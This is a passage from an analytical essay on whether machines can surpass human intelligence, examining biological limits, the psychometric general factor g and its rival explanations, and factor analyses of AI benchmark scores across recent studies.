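Bostrom thinks it would be odd if the human brain were close to the best possible, given the conditions under which it evolved. It had to fit inside a skull, run on the energy an animal could get from food, and use neurons that fire at most about 200 times a second. A machine need not share these limits. A supercomputer can fill a warehouse, and a modern processor runs at about two billion cycles a second.

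Biological brains could have been larger than ours. Nerve signals travel at up to 120 metres a second, and Bostrom calculates that a brain of 0.11 cubic metres, roughly eighty times the volume of a human brain, could still send a signal between any two points and back in a hundredth of a second. But size alone doesn't produce intelligence, since a sperm whale's brain is about five times as large as ours. The comparison shows only that a machine could have more physical capacity for computation than we do.

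A better argument concerns timing. If our ancestors became gradually more intelligent, the first species able to start a technological civilization was probably only just intelligent enough to do it. Bostrom concludes that we are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". The computer scientist Drew McDermott, who rejects Chalmers's argument, agrees that it would be surprising if the minimum intelligence for civilization were also the maximum possible. Chalmers would be surprised if the minimum were even close to the maximum. How surprised we should be depends on how possible minds are distributed, which nobody knows. Still, anyone who believes in a ceiling at our level has to explain why evolution reached it at the same time as the threshold for civilization.

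Bostrom also argues that fairly minor changes in the brain separated us from other apes and had enormous effects, so the much greater changes possible in machines should have even greater effects. This argument is less convincing. Human brains are about three and a half times the size of chimpanzees', but much of our lead comes from language, which lets each generation build on what earlier ones learned. A species can gain that ability only once, and there may be no other change as important.

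### Genes and the top of the human range

Human genetics provides more direct evidence about whether the best living minds are near a biological limit. Inherited differences in test scores seem to come from thousands of genetic variants, each with a tiny effect, and nobody has all the helpful ones. Suppose there are 10,000 equally important variants, and each person has an even chance of getting the helpful version of each. The average person would have 5,000 helpful versions, and the standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) would be 50. The luckiest person alive would have about 5,300. Someone with all 10,000 would be 100 standard deviations above the average. The physicist Stephen Hsu has used this reasoning to suggest that IQs above 1,000 are possible in principle.

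Bostrom gives lower figures. He and Shulman estimate the gain from testing several embryos from the same parents and choosing the one with the best genetic prospects for intelligence.

| Selection | Average gain in IQ points |
|---|---|
| Best of 2 embryos | 4.2 |
| Best of 10 | 11.5 |
| Best of 100 | 18.8 |
| Best of 1,000 | 24.3 |
| Best of 10, repeated for ten generations | under 130 |

Selecting from more embryos brings steeply diminishing returns, but repeating the selection over several generations largely avoids this. If scientists learned to turn embryos' stem cells into eggs and sperm, each generation might take six months or less. Bostrom puts the limit of the process at between 100 and 300 points. He thinks the average person produced this way might be at least as intelligent as anyone who has ever lived.

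These estimates assume that scientists know all the relevant variants and that their effects add together. Some of the association between a variant and test scores reflects the homes and schools of the people who carry it, so choosing that variant would raise scores less than expected. Adding the effects may work well enough among people alive today but fail far outside that range. Height, for example, also depends on thousands of variants and has a standard deviation of about seven centimetres. By Hsu's arithmetic, a man with every variant for tallness would be nearly nine metres tall, but his heart and bones would fail long before he reached that height. Breeders have raised the weight of chickens far beyond anything in their ancestors, but many of the heaviest birds can hardly walk.

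An IQ score of 300 or 1,000 would also have no meaning. Test makers set IQ by comparing people with one another, so a score of 160 represents about one person in 30,000, but there is no population that could be used to define scores that high.

These objections seriously weaken the case for the figure of 1,000, but they do much less damage to the claim that people could surpass the current best. In the example with 10,000 variants, someone with 5,400 helpful versions would already be ahead of everyone alive, and this would require the effects to keep adding up only a little beyond the range we can observe. The genetic argument makes it unlikely that the best living brains are at a biological limit, but it doesn't establish how far a brain could surpass them or how to build a machine that would.

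### Six advantages of digital minds

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages that AI systems have over brains, all of which increase with computing power. They can take in information much faster, reading several books in seconds. They can think faster, because developers can speed up each step or run more steps at once. Their working memory can be much larger than ours. They can move to a better computer, possibly while still running. Developers can copy them along with everything they have learned, whereas every child has to start from the beginning. The copies can then share what each one learns afterward, in some cases by averaging the changes to their networks.

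Brains may have advantages too. They compute partly with continuous physical quantities, which could in principle use less energy. The computer scientist Neil Lawrence argues that people form deep, abstract models of the world because they can take in and communicate so little information. Machines without this limit may not need such models and so may never develop them. Training on human writing seems to give AI systems some of our abstractions, but Genewein and colleagues are unsure whether this is enough.

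They think it unlikely that AI will level off near human ability, at least if we count what groups of AI systems can do together. This qualification matters because most of the six advantages make machines faster or more numerous, as in Bostrom's first two forms. Larger working memory is the advantage most likely to improve quality. Bostrom suggests that it might let a machine grasp intuitively relationships that we have to work out by laborious calculation. Deutsch could accept all six advantages without changing his view.

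By the DeepMind report's standard, a superintelligence must outperform tens of thousands of experts who work together for ten years. This is also largely a test of speed and numbers. Genewein and colleagues add that the machine should do the work perhaps ten times faster. Against 20,000 experts, it would have to do better in one year than they could in ten, which amounts to 200,000 person-years of work. A machine that only matched the experts in every field would fail this test, although Genewein and colleagues accept that it would arguably be a lesser kind of superintelligence.

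They estimate that effective computing power, which accounts for better hardware, greater investment and more efficient algorithms, is growing about tenfold a year. If that continued for four years, developers could run 10,000 copies of a system for every one they run today. An AI as good as a human expert might then approach the standard through copying and speed alone, if the copies worked together well. Genewein and colleagues say that the behaviour of such groups of AI systems is poorly understood.

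### Whether anyone will find the right algorithms

A sceptic can object that "the right algorithms" assumes what the argument is supposed to show. It is safe to say that machines will surpass us if someone finds good enough algorithms, just as people will live longer if someone finds a cure for ageing, but neither statement is evidence that anyone will succeed.

Mathematics can show that such algorithms exist, but Leike and Hutter's proof about approximating AIXI relies on a look-up table too large for any computer. The brain is more useful evidence because it shows that human-level intelligence fits into less than two litres of matter. If people could emulate a brain, they could run the emulation faster and copy it, which would give them Bostrom's speed and collective forms of superintelligence without discovering a new principle of thought. We have no comparable example for his third form,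 quality, because we have never met a mind with talents beyond ours.

In 2010, Chalmers called software the biggest bottleneck and wrote that "no-one has come close" to finding the right algorithms. He said he would be surprised by human-level AI within thirty years, but thought it more likely than not by 2100. Others had been much more confident. Good predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and in 1996 Yudkowsky predicted a singularity by 2021. People who agreed that such machines were possible disagreed by a century about when they would arrive, because the arguments that they are possible don't show how soon they will be built.

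Chalmers's description of the field is now out of date, and AI systems' achievements since then are better evidence about whether the search will succeed. Genewein and colleagues consider current models superhuman in many respects, though not yet general enough. The recent results they cite include a proof about the equations of fluid flow and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks.

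More computing power doesn't remove the need for better algorithms. Genewein and colleagues note that simply searching through more possibilities fails even in chess, where the large gains came from searching more efficiently. They see some theoretical reasons to think present methods could lead to superintelligence, but call these reasons "neither complete nor conclusive". Current models still have trouble learning continually, handling very long tasks and planning reliably.

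The search could therefore stall below our level, at it, or well above it. It would have to stall before machines got beyond the human range for them never to pass us. Chalmers considers whether people might be able to create intelligence up to their own level and no further. He finds this implausible because nothing about the human level makes it a natural stopping point for engineers, but he admits he can't rule it out.

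## Whether human test scores show a single ability

The best evidence for a single scale is the positive manifold: people who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others. If one ability causes this, pluralists are wrong about humans, at least, and engineers could hope to build more of that ability into a machine. But test scores can correlate for other reasons, and psychologists still disagree about the cause after more than a century.

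### Spearman's general factor

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman compared children's performance in several school subjects with their ability to tell musical notes apart. Every correlation was positive, which he explained with one general factor, *g*, plus something specific to each subject. A subject's loading is its correlation with *g*. If two subjects share nothing except *g*, their correlation should equal the product of their loadings. We can check this against Spearman's figures, which doc.surf's *g factor psychometrics* reproduces.

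| Pair | Product of loadings | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Classics and French | 0.96 × 0.88 = 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Classics and music | 0.96 × 0.65 = 0.62 | 0.63 |
| English and mathematics | 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Mathematics and pitch | 0.75 × 0.67 = 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Pitch and music | 0.67 × 0.65 = 0.43 | 0.40 |

One number per subject comes close to predicting how all the subjects are related.

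A smaller example shows how statisticians measure the strength of a general factor. Suppose three tests each correlate at 0.5 with the other two. We rescale each test to have a variance of 1, so the total variance is 3. The best single summary of the scores, known as the first principal component, weights the tests equally. The sum of the three scores has a variance of 3 + 6 × 0.5, or 6. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, so we divide by 3 to get the component's variance, or eigenvalue, which is 2. The component therefore accounts for 2 of the 3 units of variance, or 67 percent. The other two components have eigenvalues of 0.5 each.

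That percentage can overstate how much the tests have in common. Three tests with nothing in common would still give 33 percent, since each component would account for one of the three units of variance. The share also depends on the number of tests. Ten tests that all correlate at 0.5 would give 55 percent. The component also includes some of the variance specific to each test. In a model that counts only what the tests share, each test has a loading of about 0.71 on *g*, and *g* accounts for half the variance (0.71 × 0.71 ≈ 0.5).

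*g* typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variance in scores on real sets of tests, according to Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021) in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*. It also predicts school results, job performance and health better than specific abilities do on their own.

### How far *g* depends on the tests

The psychologist John Carroll reanalysed more than 460 sets of test scores in 1993. In *The evolution of general intelligence*, Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017) credit his work with making *g* widely accepted. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, which combines his results with earlier work by Raymond Cattell and John Horn, has three levels. The lowest contains narrow abilities, such as remembering a string of digits. The middle level contains broad abilities, including fluid reasoning, which people use on unfamiliar problems, and crystallised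 knowledge, which they gain through learning. The top level is *g*. Conway and colleagues call this an excellent model of how scores vary together, but not a theory of what happens in anyone's mind. The AGI Score, which has ten equally weighted domains, is partly based on this model.

If *g* depended on which tests psychologists chose, different sets of tests should produce different versions of it. Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues (2004) checked this in *Just one g* with 436 adults, most of them twins who had grown up apart or members of the twins' families. The adults took 42 tests from three batteries that different groups of psychologists had designed. The researchers extracted a general factor from each battery, and the three factors correlated at 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00. *Still just 1 g* (2008) repeated the analysis with five batteries.

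Earlier checks had been less convincing because they compared different ways of weighting the same tests. The statistician Samuel Wilks had shown in 1938 that if many scores all correlate positively, almost any two sums of them with positive weights will rank people in nearly the same order. Those checks are therefore weak evidence for *g*. Wilks's theorem is also an answer to Chilson and Schwitzgebel's pluralist objection that any weighting of abilities is arbitrary, because the choice of weights usually makes little difference to the ranking of people who take a broad set of tests.

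Johnson and colleagues estimate that *g* accounts for perhaps half of the variability in mental ability, and they warn against treating the rest as noise, because tests can measure much of it reliably. Loadings on *g* ranged from 0.31 for tracing a path through a grid of dots to 0.85 for working out relationships in a family tree. The researchers left out tests of originality, drawing and hearing to save time, and one of aesthetic judgement because they didn't consider it directly relevant to cognitive ability. Their result therefore concerns the abilities that psychologists usually test.

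It is also unclear what *g* consists of. The vocabulary tests had loadings above 0.8, while Raven's matrices, abstract pattern puzzles often regarded as the purest test of *g*, had one of 0.67. But *More than just 1 g* points out that when researchers group tests into broad abilities, fluid reasoning is more closely related to *g* than crystallised knowledge is.

### The same correlations without a single cause

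*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) distinguishes psychometric *g*, a statistical summary of test scores, from psychological *g*, a single capacity that would explain them. Hardly anyone disputes psychometric *g*, but the case for psychological *g* is weaker because at least three other mechanisms can produce the same correlations between scores.

The psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed one of them in 1916. In his account, the mind has many small, independent elements, which he called bonds, and each test draws on a sample of them. Suppose there are 1,000 bonds and each test uses a random 500. Two tests will share about 250. If all bonds matter equally, their correlation is the fraction they share, 250 ÷ 500, or 0.5. Three such tests will on average have the same correlations as in the earlier example, so their first component will also account for about 67 percent of the variance.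 Ten such tests will all share only about one of the 1,000 bonds, but their first component will still account for about 55 percent of the variance.

Thomson's model can also reproduce the result in *Just one g*. Total scores on two separate batteries of 20 such tests would correlate at about 0.95, and at nearly 1 after correcting for what is specific to each test, because a battery with enough tests samples almost the whole mind. Near-perfect agreement between batteries therefore shows that they measure the same thing, but that thing could be a sum of a thousand unrelated parts.

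Thomson never said what the bonds were, and random sampling doesn't explain why spatial tests correlate more strongly with one another than with verbal ones. Kovacs and Conway (2016) try to fix both problems in *Process Overlap Theory*. In their account, a spatial test draws on spatial processes and a verbal test on verbal ones, but both also draw on executive processes, which keep a goal in mind, direct attention and suppress distractions. Tests of all kinds correlate because they overlap in the executive processes they use, though no single process is used in every test question. Tests of the same kind correlate more strongly because they also share processes specific to that kind.

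The theory also treats executive processes as a bottleneck. A strong spatial process can make up for another that is weak, but not for poor attention. In the theory, the chance of solving a puzzle is the product of the chances of meeting each kind of demand. Someone with a 50 percent chance of meeting the executive demands and a 90 percent chance of meeting the spatial ones will succeed 45 percent of the time. Perfect spatial ability would raise this only to 50 percent.

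Kovacs and Conway (2019) conclude that IQ is an index of specific abilities and doesn't reflect an underlying general one. Similarly, a price index summarises what shops charge but doesn't cause them to change their prices. Conway and colleagues admit that the theory behind this view doesn't yet specify which executive processes matter or how they are related.

Mutualism, the third alternative, starts from child development. In *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues compare the mind to a lake. Lakes with cleaner water may also have more kinds of fish and plants, but a biologist would look at how the parts of the lake affect one another before looking for a general factor of lakes. Mental abilities may help one another in the same way. For example, a better short-term memory helps a child develop better strategies, which in turn help the child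 use memory more efficiently.

In their main simulation, each of 1,000 imaginary people has 16 mental processes that grow quickly and then level off. Each process has its own limit, which varies from person to person independently of the others, and each gives every other process a small boost. The final levels satisfy this equation:

final level = own limit + 0.05 × (sum of the other fifteen final levels)

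If every limit is 3, every process ends at 12, because its own limit contributes 3 and the other 15 processes each add 0.05 × 12, for a total of 9. If one person's limit for memory is 4 instead, her memory ends about 1.14 higher and each of her other processes about 0.19 higher. An advantage in any one process spreads a little to all the others, and in the simulation the 16 processes correlated at about 0.5. A factor analysis found one strong general factor, although the model contains no such quantity. When van der Maas and colleagues removed the boosts and made the limits correlate instead, as a single cause might, the results looked almost the same.

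### What would tell the explanations apart

The correlations fit every account, so researchers need other evidence. They could look for tests that each isolate a single mental process. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* explains that correlations between such tests would disappear if Thomson were right. Under mutualism they would remain, because the processes themselves become correlated as a child grows up. However, nobody seems able to make such tests.

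Brain injuries sometimes damage one ability and spare others that normally correlate with it. This fits poorly with Thomson's model, which predicts more general damage, but it is consistent with mutualism, in which two abilities can help each other develop without depending on each other afterwards.

Studies of child development provide some evidence for mutualism. Nancy Bayley found almost no correlation between test scores in the first three years of life and scores at 18. The model predicts this because, in the model, early differences reflect starting points and growth rates, which don't affect final levels. A strong general factor in infants would count against the model. Vocabulary and reasoning also seem to help each other grow, since people who score higher on one go on to gain more on the other. There would be no particular reason to expect this if a single fixed cause explained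 the scores.

The clearest evidence for a single cause would be a measurable property of the brain or mind that correlated perfectly with *g*, and van der Maas and colleagues accept that finding one would refute their model. Researchers have tried mental speed, brain size and many other candidates without agreeing on any. Working memory comes closest. Burkart and colleagues report that its average correlation with *g* is 0.72, and in some studies the two were statistically indistinguishable. But working memory may itself consist of several processes, as Conway and colleagues argue, in which case it would explain *g* without being a single ability. The different mechanisms could also operate together. The evidence so far makes a single cause look less likely than it did to Spearman, but doesn't rule one out.

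### What an IQ score means

Early intelligence testers divided a child's mental age by the child's real age and multiplied by 100. A ten-year-old who did as well as an average twelve-year-old scored 120. This ratio makes little sense for adults, so modern test makers use ranks instead. They give the test to a large sample, find where each raw mark falls in that sample, and convert its rank to a position on a normal curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. A score of 115 is higher than about 84 percent of scores, and 130 is higher than about 98 percent.

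The bell shape therefore comes from the conversion and does not show how intelligence is distributed. Going from 100 to 115 means overtaking 34 percent of the population, while going from 145 to 160 means overtaking about 0.13 percent. The method does not show that these two steps represent equal amounts of intelligence.

The number of people ranked also limits how high a score can go, so Hsu's figure of 1,000 has no meaning. The top rank among eight billion people corresponds to an IQ of about 195. A score of 1,000 would be 60 standard deviations above the mean, and on a normal curve, about one person in 10^784 would score that high.

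IQ scores also depend on the population used for comparison. If everyone's reasoning improved by the same amount, the average IQ would still be 100 once test makers updated their sample. Something similar happened gradually during the twentieth century, when test performance rose by about one standard deviation per generation. The adults in *Just one g* had an average IQ of 118.5, but only in comparison with people tested in the 1950s.

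A machine's score on an IQ test shows where its marks would rank among people's. If it answers everything correctly, it will get the highest score available, and so will any better machine. The score may also fail to predict anything else about the machine. People who can repeat long strings of digits tend to have larger vocabularies, but a simple program can repeat a million digits with no vocabulary at all.

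A related limitation of *g* is that it describes differences between people. Suppose a thousand exact copies of one person took the same tests. Apart from luck, their marks would be identical, leaving no differences for a general factor to explain, yet each copy would be as intelligent as the original. For the same reason, *g* largely misses abilities that nearly everyone has. Almost every child learns to speak, so the ability to use language does little to separate one person from another, even though it may do more than anything else to separate people from chimpanzees. *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS*, a study of a widely used IQ test, describes how the theory of general intelligence treats a statistic about many people as something inside each of them, an inference that needs its own evidence.

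### General factors in other species

Studies of animals might show whether a general factor requires a human mind. Burkart and colleagues reviewed evidence on differences both within and between species.

Within species, the best results come from mice. Researchers typically gave them about five tasks, such as learning a maze, telling smells apart and avoiding a shock, and found a general factor that explained 30 to 40 percent of the variance. Mice with higher scores on this factor were also better at a task that required reasoning by elimination, and differences in fearfulness didn't account for the result. One study of 60 mice found no general factor, though.

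The results for chimpanzees conflict. One team tested 106 chimpanzees and 105 two-year-old children on 15 tasks and found no clear general factor in either group. Another team gave 99 chimpanzees 13 tasks, most of them from the same battery, and found a general factor that was about 53 percent heritable. Since the first team didn't find a clear general factor in human children either, its negative result for chimpanzees is hard to interpret.

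Comparisons between species seem to give more support to a single scale of intelligence. Researchers collected records of innovation, tool use, deception, learning from others and getting at hidden food for 62 primate species. One factor accounted for 65 percent of the variance, and species that scored higher on it tended to have larger brains. But another team found no general factor when it analysed how 99 individual animals from seven primate species did on 17 tasks. Burkart and colleagues suggest this was because the species were too similar and the individual scores too noisy. They also warn that a general factor will look stronger when a sample ranges from lemurs to great apes.

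Many animal studies are very small. In one, 16 New Zealand robins attempted six tasks, and the first component accounted for 34 percent of the variance in their scores. By a rough calculation, it would account for about a third by chance if the six tasks were unrelated. It matters more whether all the tasks load on that component in the same direction, which unrelated tasks would do only about one time in 32. *A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems*, a study of pheasants, reviewed three earlier searches for a general factor and found that 26 of their 45 correlations between tasks were below 0.25.

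Critics also object to the interpretation. In *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017) call general intelligence "a statistical abstraction, not a cognitive trait", and deny that it can show how minds evolved. *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence* (Arden and Zietsch, 2017) also raises concerns about ranking species by cognitive ability. Woodley of Menie, Fernandes and colleagues (2017) defend the general factor in *General intelligence is a source of individual differences between species*. Even if they are right, species can still have specialised skills. Food-storing birds, for example, have a spatial memory that, according to Burkart and colleagues, typically doesn't help with other problems.

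### From people to machines

A general factor is compatible with most pairs of people each outscoring the other on at least one test. If two people differ in *g* by one standard deviation and take ten tests, each with a *g* loading of 0.71, the person with the lower *g* has about a 24 percent chance of scoring higher on any one test. The person with the higher *g* has only about a 6 percent chance of scoring higher on all ten. That chance rises to 44 percent if they are two standard deviations apart, and to 98 percent if they are four apart.

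So a large enough lead in *g* would amount to the dominance that Good's definition requires. Kelly's argument from the number of mental abilities is much weaker if abilities are linked like this. But to surpass all of us, a machine would need a bigger lead than the calculation for two people suggests, because the best mathematician and the best translator are usually different people, and neither necessarily has the highest *g*.

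Human scores can't show whether a machine's abilities are linked in the same way, and the competing explanations of *g* imply different things for machines. If a single property such as mental speed were the cause, engineers might raise every ability by increasing it. If mutualism is right, abilities are linked because they help each other develop, and a machine assembled from separately trained parts might lack those links. If process overlap theory applies to machines, a machine with weak attention or working memory would fail at many kinds of task, however good its specialised skills.

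## Whether the abilities of AI systems rise together

Researchers can look for a general factor in AI by treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, as a test. Many studies find that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others. This pattern, called a positive manifold, is often stronger among models than among people. Its meaning is less clear, because developers build models to do well on benchmarks.

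### The first studies

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed the scores of 29 language models on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, slightly higher than is usual for people. Three factors, for comprehension, reasoning and predicting the next word of a text, together explained 82 percent of the variance. The researchers concluded that the capabilities of language models "are not monolithic", but with only 29 models, the three factors fitted the data poorly. Comprehension correlated at about 0.5 with reasoning, so a general factor might underlie all three.

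They found that models with instruction tuning, which is extra training in following a user's requests, tended to score higher on the reasoning factor and lower on the factor for predicting text. Instruction tuning may therefore raise one ability and lower another, which would be hard to explain if models differed in only one underlying ability.

Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used a much larger sample. They took 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and removed near-copies, leaving 591. The average correlation between scores on the 12 tests was 0.73. Models with more parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, tended to score higher on the general factor, although the gains diminished as models grew.

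They also point out that a general factor describes how scores vary together, not how high they are, so it can appear among weak models as easily as among strong ones. They leave open whether the factor reflects intelligence or achievement, meaning expertise that the models acquired in training. Chollet has a similar worry, that developers can increase a system's skill by training it on more data without making it more intelligent.

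### Putting models and benchmarks on one scale

Most benchmarks are useful for only a few years. Old models score zero on the new ones and new models get nearly everything right on the old ones, so a direct comparison between them shows little. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, get round this by estimating the capability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together:

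score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 percent. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. If α is 1, a model with capability one unit above the difficulty scores 73 percent, and a model one unit below scores 27 percent.

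Ho and colleagues fitted this equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It can compare two models that never took the same test if other models took both tests. The fit put GPT-4, from March 2023, at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The best models had been gaining about 0.55 units a year.

The scale's zero is the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, so ratios between scores have no meaning, and GPT-5 isn't 1.66 times as capable as GPT-4. Differences are meaningful because each extra unit of capability multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same amount. But this equal spacing comes from the assumed curve. We could stretch one part of the scale and bend the curve to match without changing any predicted score.

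Ho and colleagues say that one number can't fully describe what a model can do. Anthropic's Claude models did better than the equation predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while some of Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. Like any composite index, the scale also depends on how its parts are weighted. If someone split one benchmark into two similar halves, its influence would roughly double, although the questions would be the same. The collection of benchmarks also leans towards mathematics and reasoning, so a model that is good at those will rank higher than it would on a different collection.

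Still, a single number explained 71 percent of the variation, on average, on benchmarks with more than 25 scores. Epoch AI, the research group where several of the paper's authors work, publishes a regularly updated version of this number called the Epoch Capabilities Index. It justifies the index by the agreement between benchmarks, which have a median rank correlation of 0.73. The figure is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for those in different categories. If mathematics and coding were largely separate abilities in these models, we would expect a much bigger gap.

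Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines what the index leaves out. In the data behind the index, the first component accounted for about half the variance and gave positive weight to the benchmarks that mattered most. Models scored high on the second component if they were good at carrying out long tasks on a computer but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, so the component was named "Claudiness". It was only slightly larger than chance would produce, which makes it weak evidence for a second dimension, though it fits Anthropic's known emphasis on coding.

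### Removing the effect of size

Larger models tend to be better at most things, so a general factor might be little more than a measure of size. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tested this on 4,395 models and 19 kinds of puzzle, which included detecting sarcasm, counting objects and tracking things as they change places. Kearns predicted each model's score on each puzzle from its number of parameters, then correlated the errors. This adjustment for size lowered the average correlation between puzzles from 0.64 to 0.48.

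Size therefore explains only part of the positive manifold. It accounted for slightly less than half of the variation in models' scores on the dominant factor, so Kearns goes further than the results support in calling that factor a proxy for model scale. The largest factor carried 72 percent of the shared variance in a standard analysis and 41 percent in Kearns's own model, which includes size. Rescaling the scores to allow for floors and ceilings caused this drop, since the share was also 41 percent when Kearns rescaled the scores but left size out.

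If a bigger network makes a model better at everything, size is one of the causes of general capability, so we should also be careful about treating it as a nuisance variable. Removing its effect tests whether abilities still go together among models of the same size, and they do.

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analysed more than 4,000 models from the same leaderboard on six benchmarks. They compared six possible structures and preferred one with a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. The general factor rose steadily with model size. Most of the separate factors hardly rose, but the one for a test of broad academic knowledge did. Models set up for chat scored much higher on the separate factor for instruction following, but lower on the one for a test built on long stories such as murder mysteries. As in the 2023 study by Burnell and colleagues,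 developers' choices seem to move some abilities in opposite directions.

A single score can separate strong models from weak ones and still be a poor guide to which is the strongest. When Hardy and colleagues ranked models by the general factor and corrected for other influences, the overall order changed only moderately, but just one model from the leaderboard's top 1 percent remained in the top 1 percent.

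### Whether the general factor is weakening

If developers have started to specialise, the general factor should account for less of the variance in newer models. Krakauer looked for this change in 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Four benchmarks, covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming, had enough results to compare periods.

| Period | Models with all four scores | Variance explained by the first component |
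|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 64% |

The last period begins with reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which work through many intermediate steps before they answer. Krakauer suggests that these models added a second dimension, which separates models that search deeply for an answer from models that recall a great deal.

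Four models are far too few to show this. By a rough calculation, four unrelated benchmarks given to four models would produce a first component of about 60 percent by chance, so the figure of 64 percent is compatible with almost anything, including no change. Krakauer acknowledges that the last period can't be tested statistically and calls its second factor a descriptive observation.

The two middle periods, with seven models each, make a somewhat better comparison. With a fifth benchmark added, on graduate-level science, the first component's share of the variance fell from 92 to 77 percent. Krakauer attributes this to real divergence, arguing that models in the same period came out only months apart. But the first of these periods lasted about a year and included models of widely different ability, from Llama 2 to Claude 3. Average scores then rose from 59 to 80 percent, which left less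 room for models to differ.

A narrower range of general capability among the models can produce the same drop without any specialisation. Suppose 90 percent of the variance on each of five benchmarks reflects general capability and 10 percent is specific to that benchmark. Any two benchmarks will correlate at 0.9, and the first component will explain 92 percent of the variance. If the standard deviation of general capability is half as large in the next group of models, while the benchmark-specific variance stays the same, the correlations fall to 0.69 and the first component explains 75 percent.

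Saturation makes this worse, because when every leading model scores above 90 percent on a benchmark, minor problems such as a badly worded question account for more of the remaining differences in their scores.

Krakauer also subtracted the general factor from the scores and found that most of the remaining correlations were negative. He takes this as a sign that models gain some abilities at the expense of others. However, the subtraction itself produces negative correlations. If five benchmarks contribute about equally to the first component, each model's remaining scores must add up to roughly zero, so a model above its own average on one benchmark must be below it on others. That alone would make the average correlation about −0.25, and Krakauer's was −0.24. The individual correlations are more informative than their average. Competition mathematics was still positively correlated with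 graduate science, and school arithmetic with programming, which suggests two smaller clusters beneath the general factor.

### Release dates and held-out scores

In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) used more data and fixed the hypotheses before collecting it. The scores, from 6 July 2026, came from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs every benchmark itself in the same way. Zhu kept 421 configurations, each one model at one setting, such as high or low reasoning effort. The main results depend on only the 96 configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid work, such as dealing with a bank's customers. The rest cover science, programming, long documents and following instructions.

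Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, at 0.79 on average, and the first component accounted for 79 percent of the variance. Zhu also extracted three factors, and the first accounted for 74.5 percent of the shared variance. The four work benchmarks didn't form a factor of their own under the rule Zhu had chosen in advance.

About half of the variation in the first factor was associated with the models' release dates. This is a serious complication, because coding and chemistry scores would correlate across several years of AI models even if separate teams had improved each by unrelated methods. In the same way, shoe size would correlate strongly with vocabulary among children aged 4 to 14 if we didn't allow for age, because older children have bigger feet and know more words.

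Zhu therefore removed the date trend from every benchmark and repeated the analysis. The first factor remained dominant, but its share fell by 14.9 points, to 59.6 percent. The 95 percent interval for this fall runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so the true effect could be zero or more than twice as large. When Zhu counted each underlying model only once, the fall was 24.1 points. Krakauer had made a similar correction on 19 models and also found that a dominant factor remained, with the first component falling from 90 to 77 percent.

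The corrected and uncorrected figures are both imperfect. The date trend includes real progress, as Zhu notes. If one general ability had been responsible for all the improvement since 2023, removing the trend would remove most of the evidence for it. The correction is useful mainly for comparing models released at about the same time. If models that are unusually good at science for their date are also unusually good at programming, release date can't explain the link.

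In the last part of the study, Zhu tested whether one number is enough to predict a benchmark score. Zhu hid each benchmark in turn and predicted it from the other eleven, first using their simple average and then using three factors. On the four work benchmarks, the average explained 77 percent of the variation and the three factors explained 81 percent. This gain was small but unlikely to be due to chance, and seven of the other eight benchmarks also showed a gain. However, the result depended on the prediction method. Methods that add up weighted factors did better with three factors, while methods based on decision trees, which were less accurate overall, did better with the average.

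So the same data supported one factor by one test and several by another. The first test keeps a factor only if it is larger than chance would produce, and with 96 models a factor has to be large to pass. An ability can be too minor to pass and still help predict how a model will do. Finding one factor therefore doesn't show that only one ability exists.

### Why researchers count different numbers of factors

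Other recent studies also found a large first factor, but they differ on how many factors there are. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found one factor that explained 75 percent of the variance, and presented this partly as a criticism of the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one factor explained almost 70 percent, but up to three passed the test against chance. A team led by Aviya Maimon, whose work Zhu reviews, found eight factors.

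| Study | Models | Tests | Rule for keeping factors | Factors kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Balance of fit and simplicity | 3 |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Larger than in random data | 5 |
| Maimon's team | 60 | 44 | Larger than one test's variance, plus a target for total variance | 8 |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | Larger than in random data | 1 |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | Best fit after a penalty for complexity | 4 |

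Zhu's two rows use the same scores and differ only in the rule. The number of models also matters. Random data for thousands of models contain only very weak patterns, so a small factor can stand out from them when it couldn't with 96 models.

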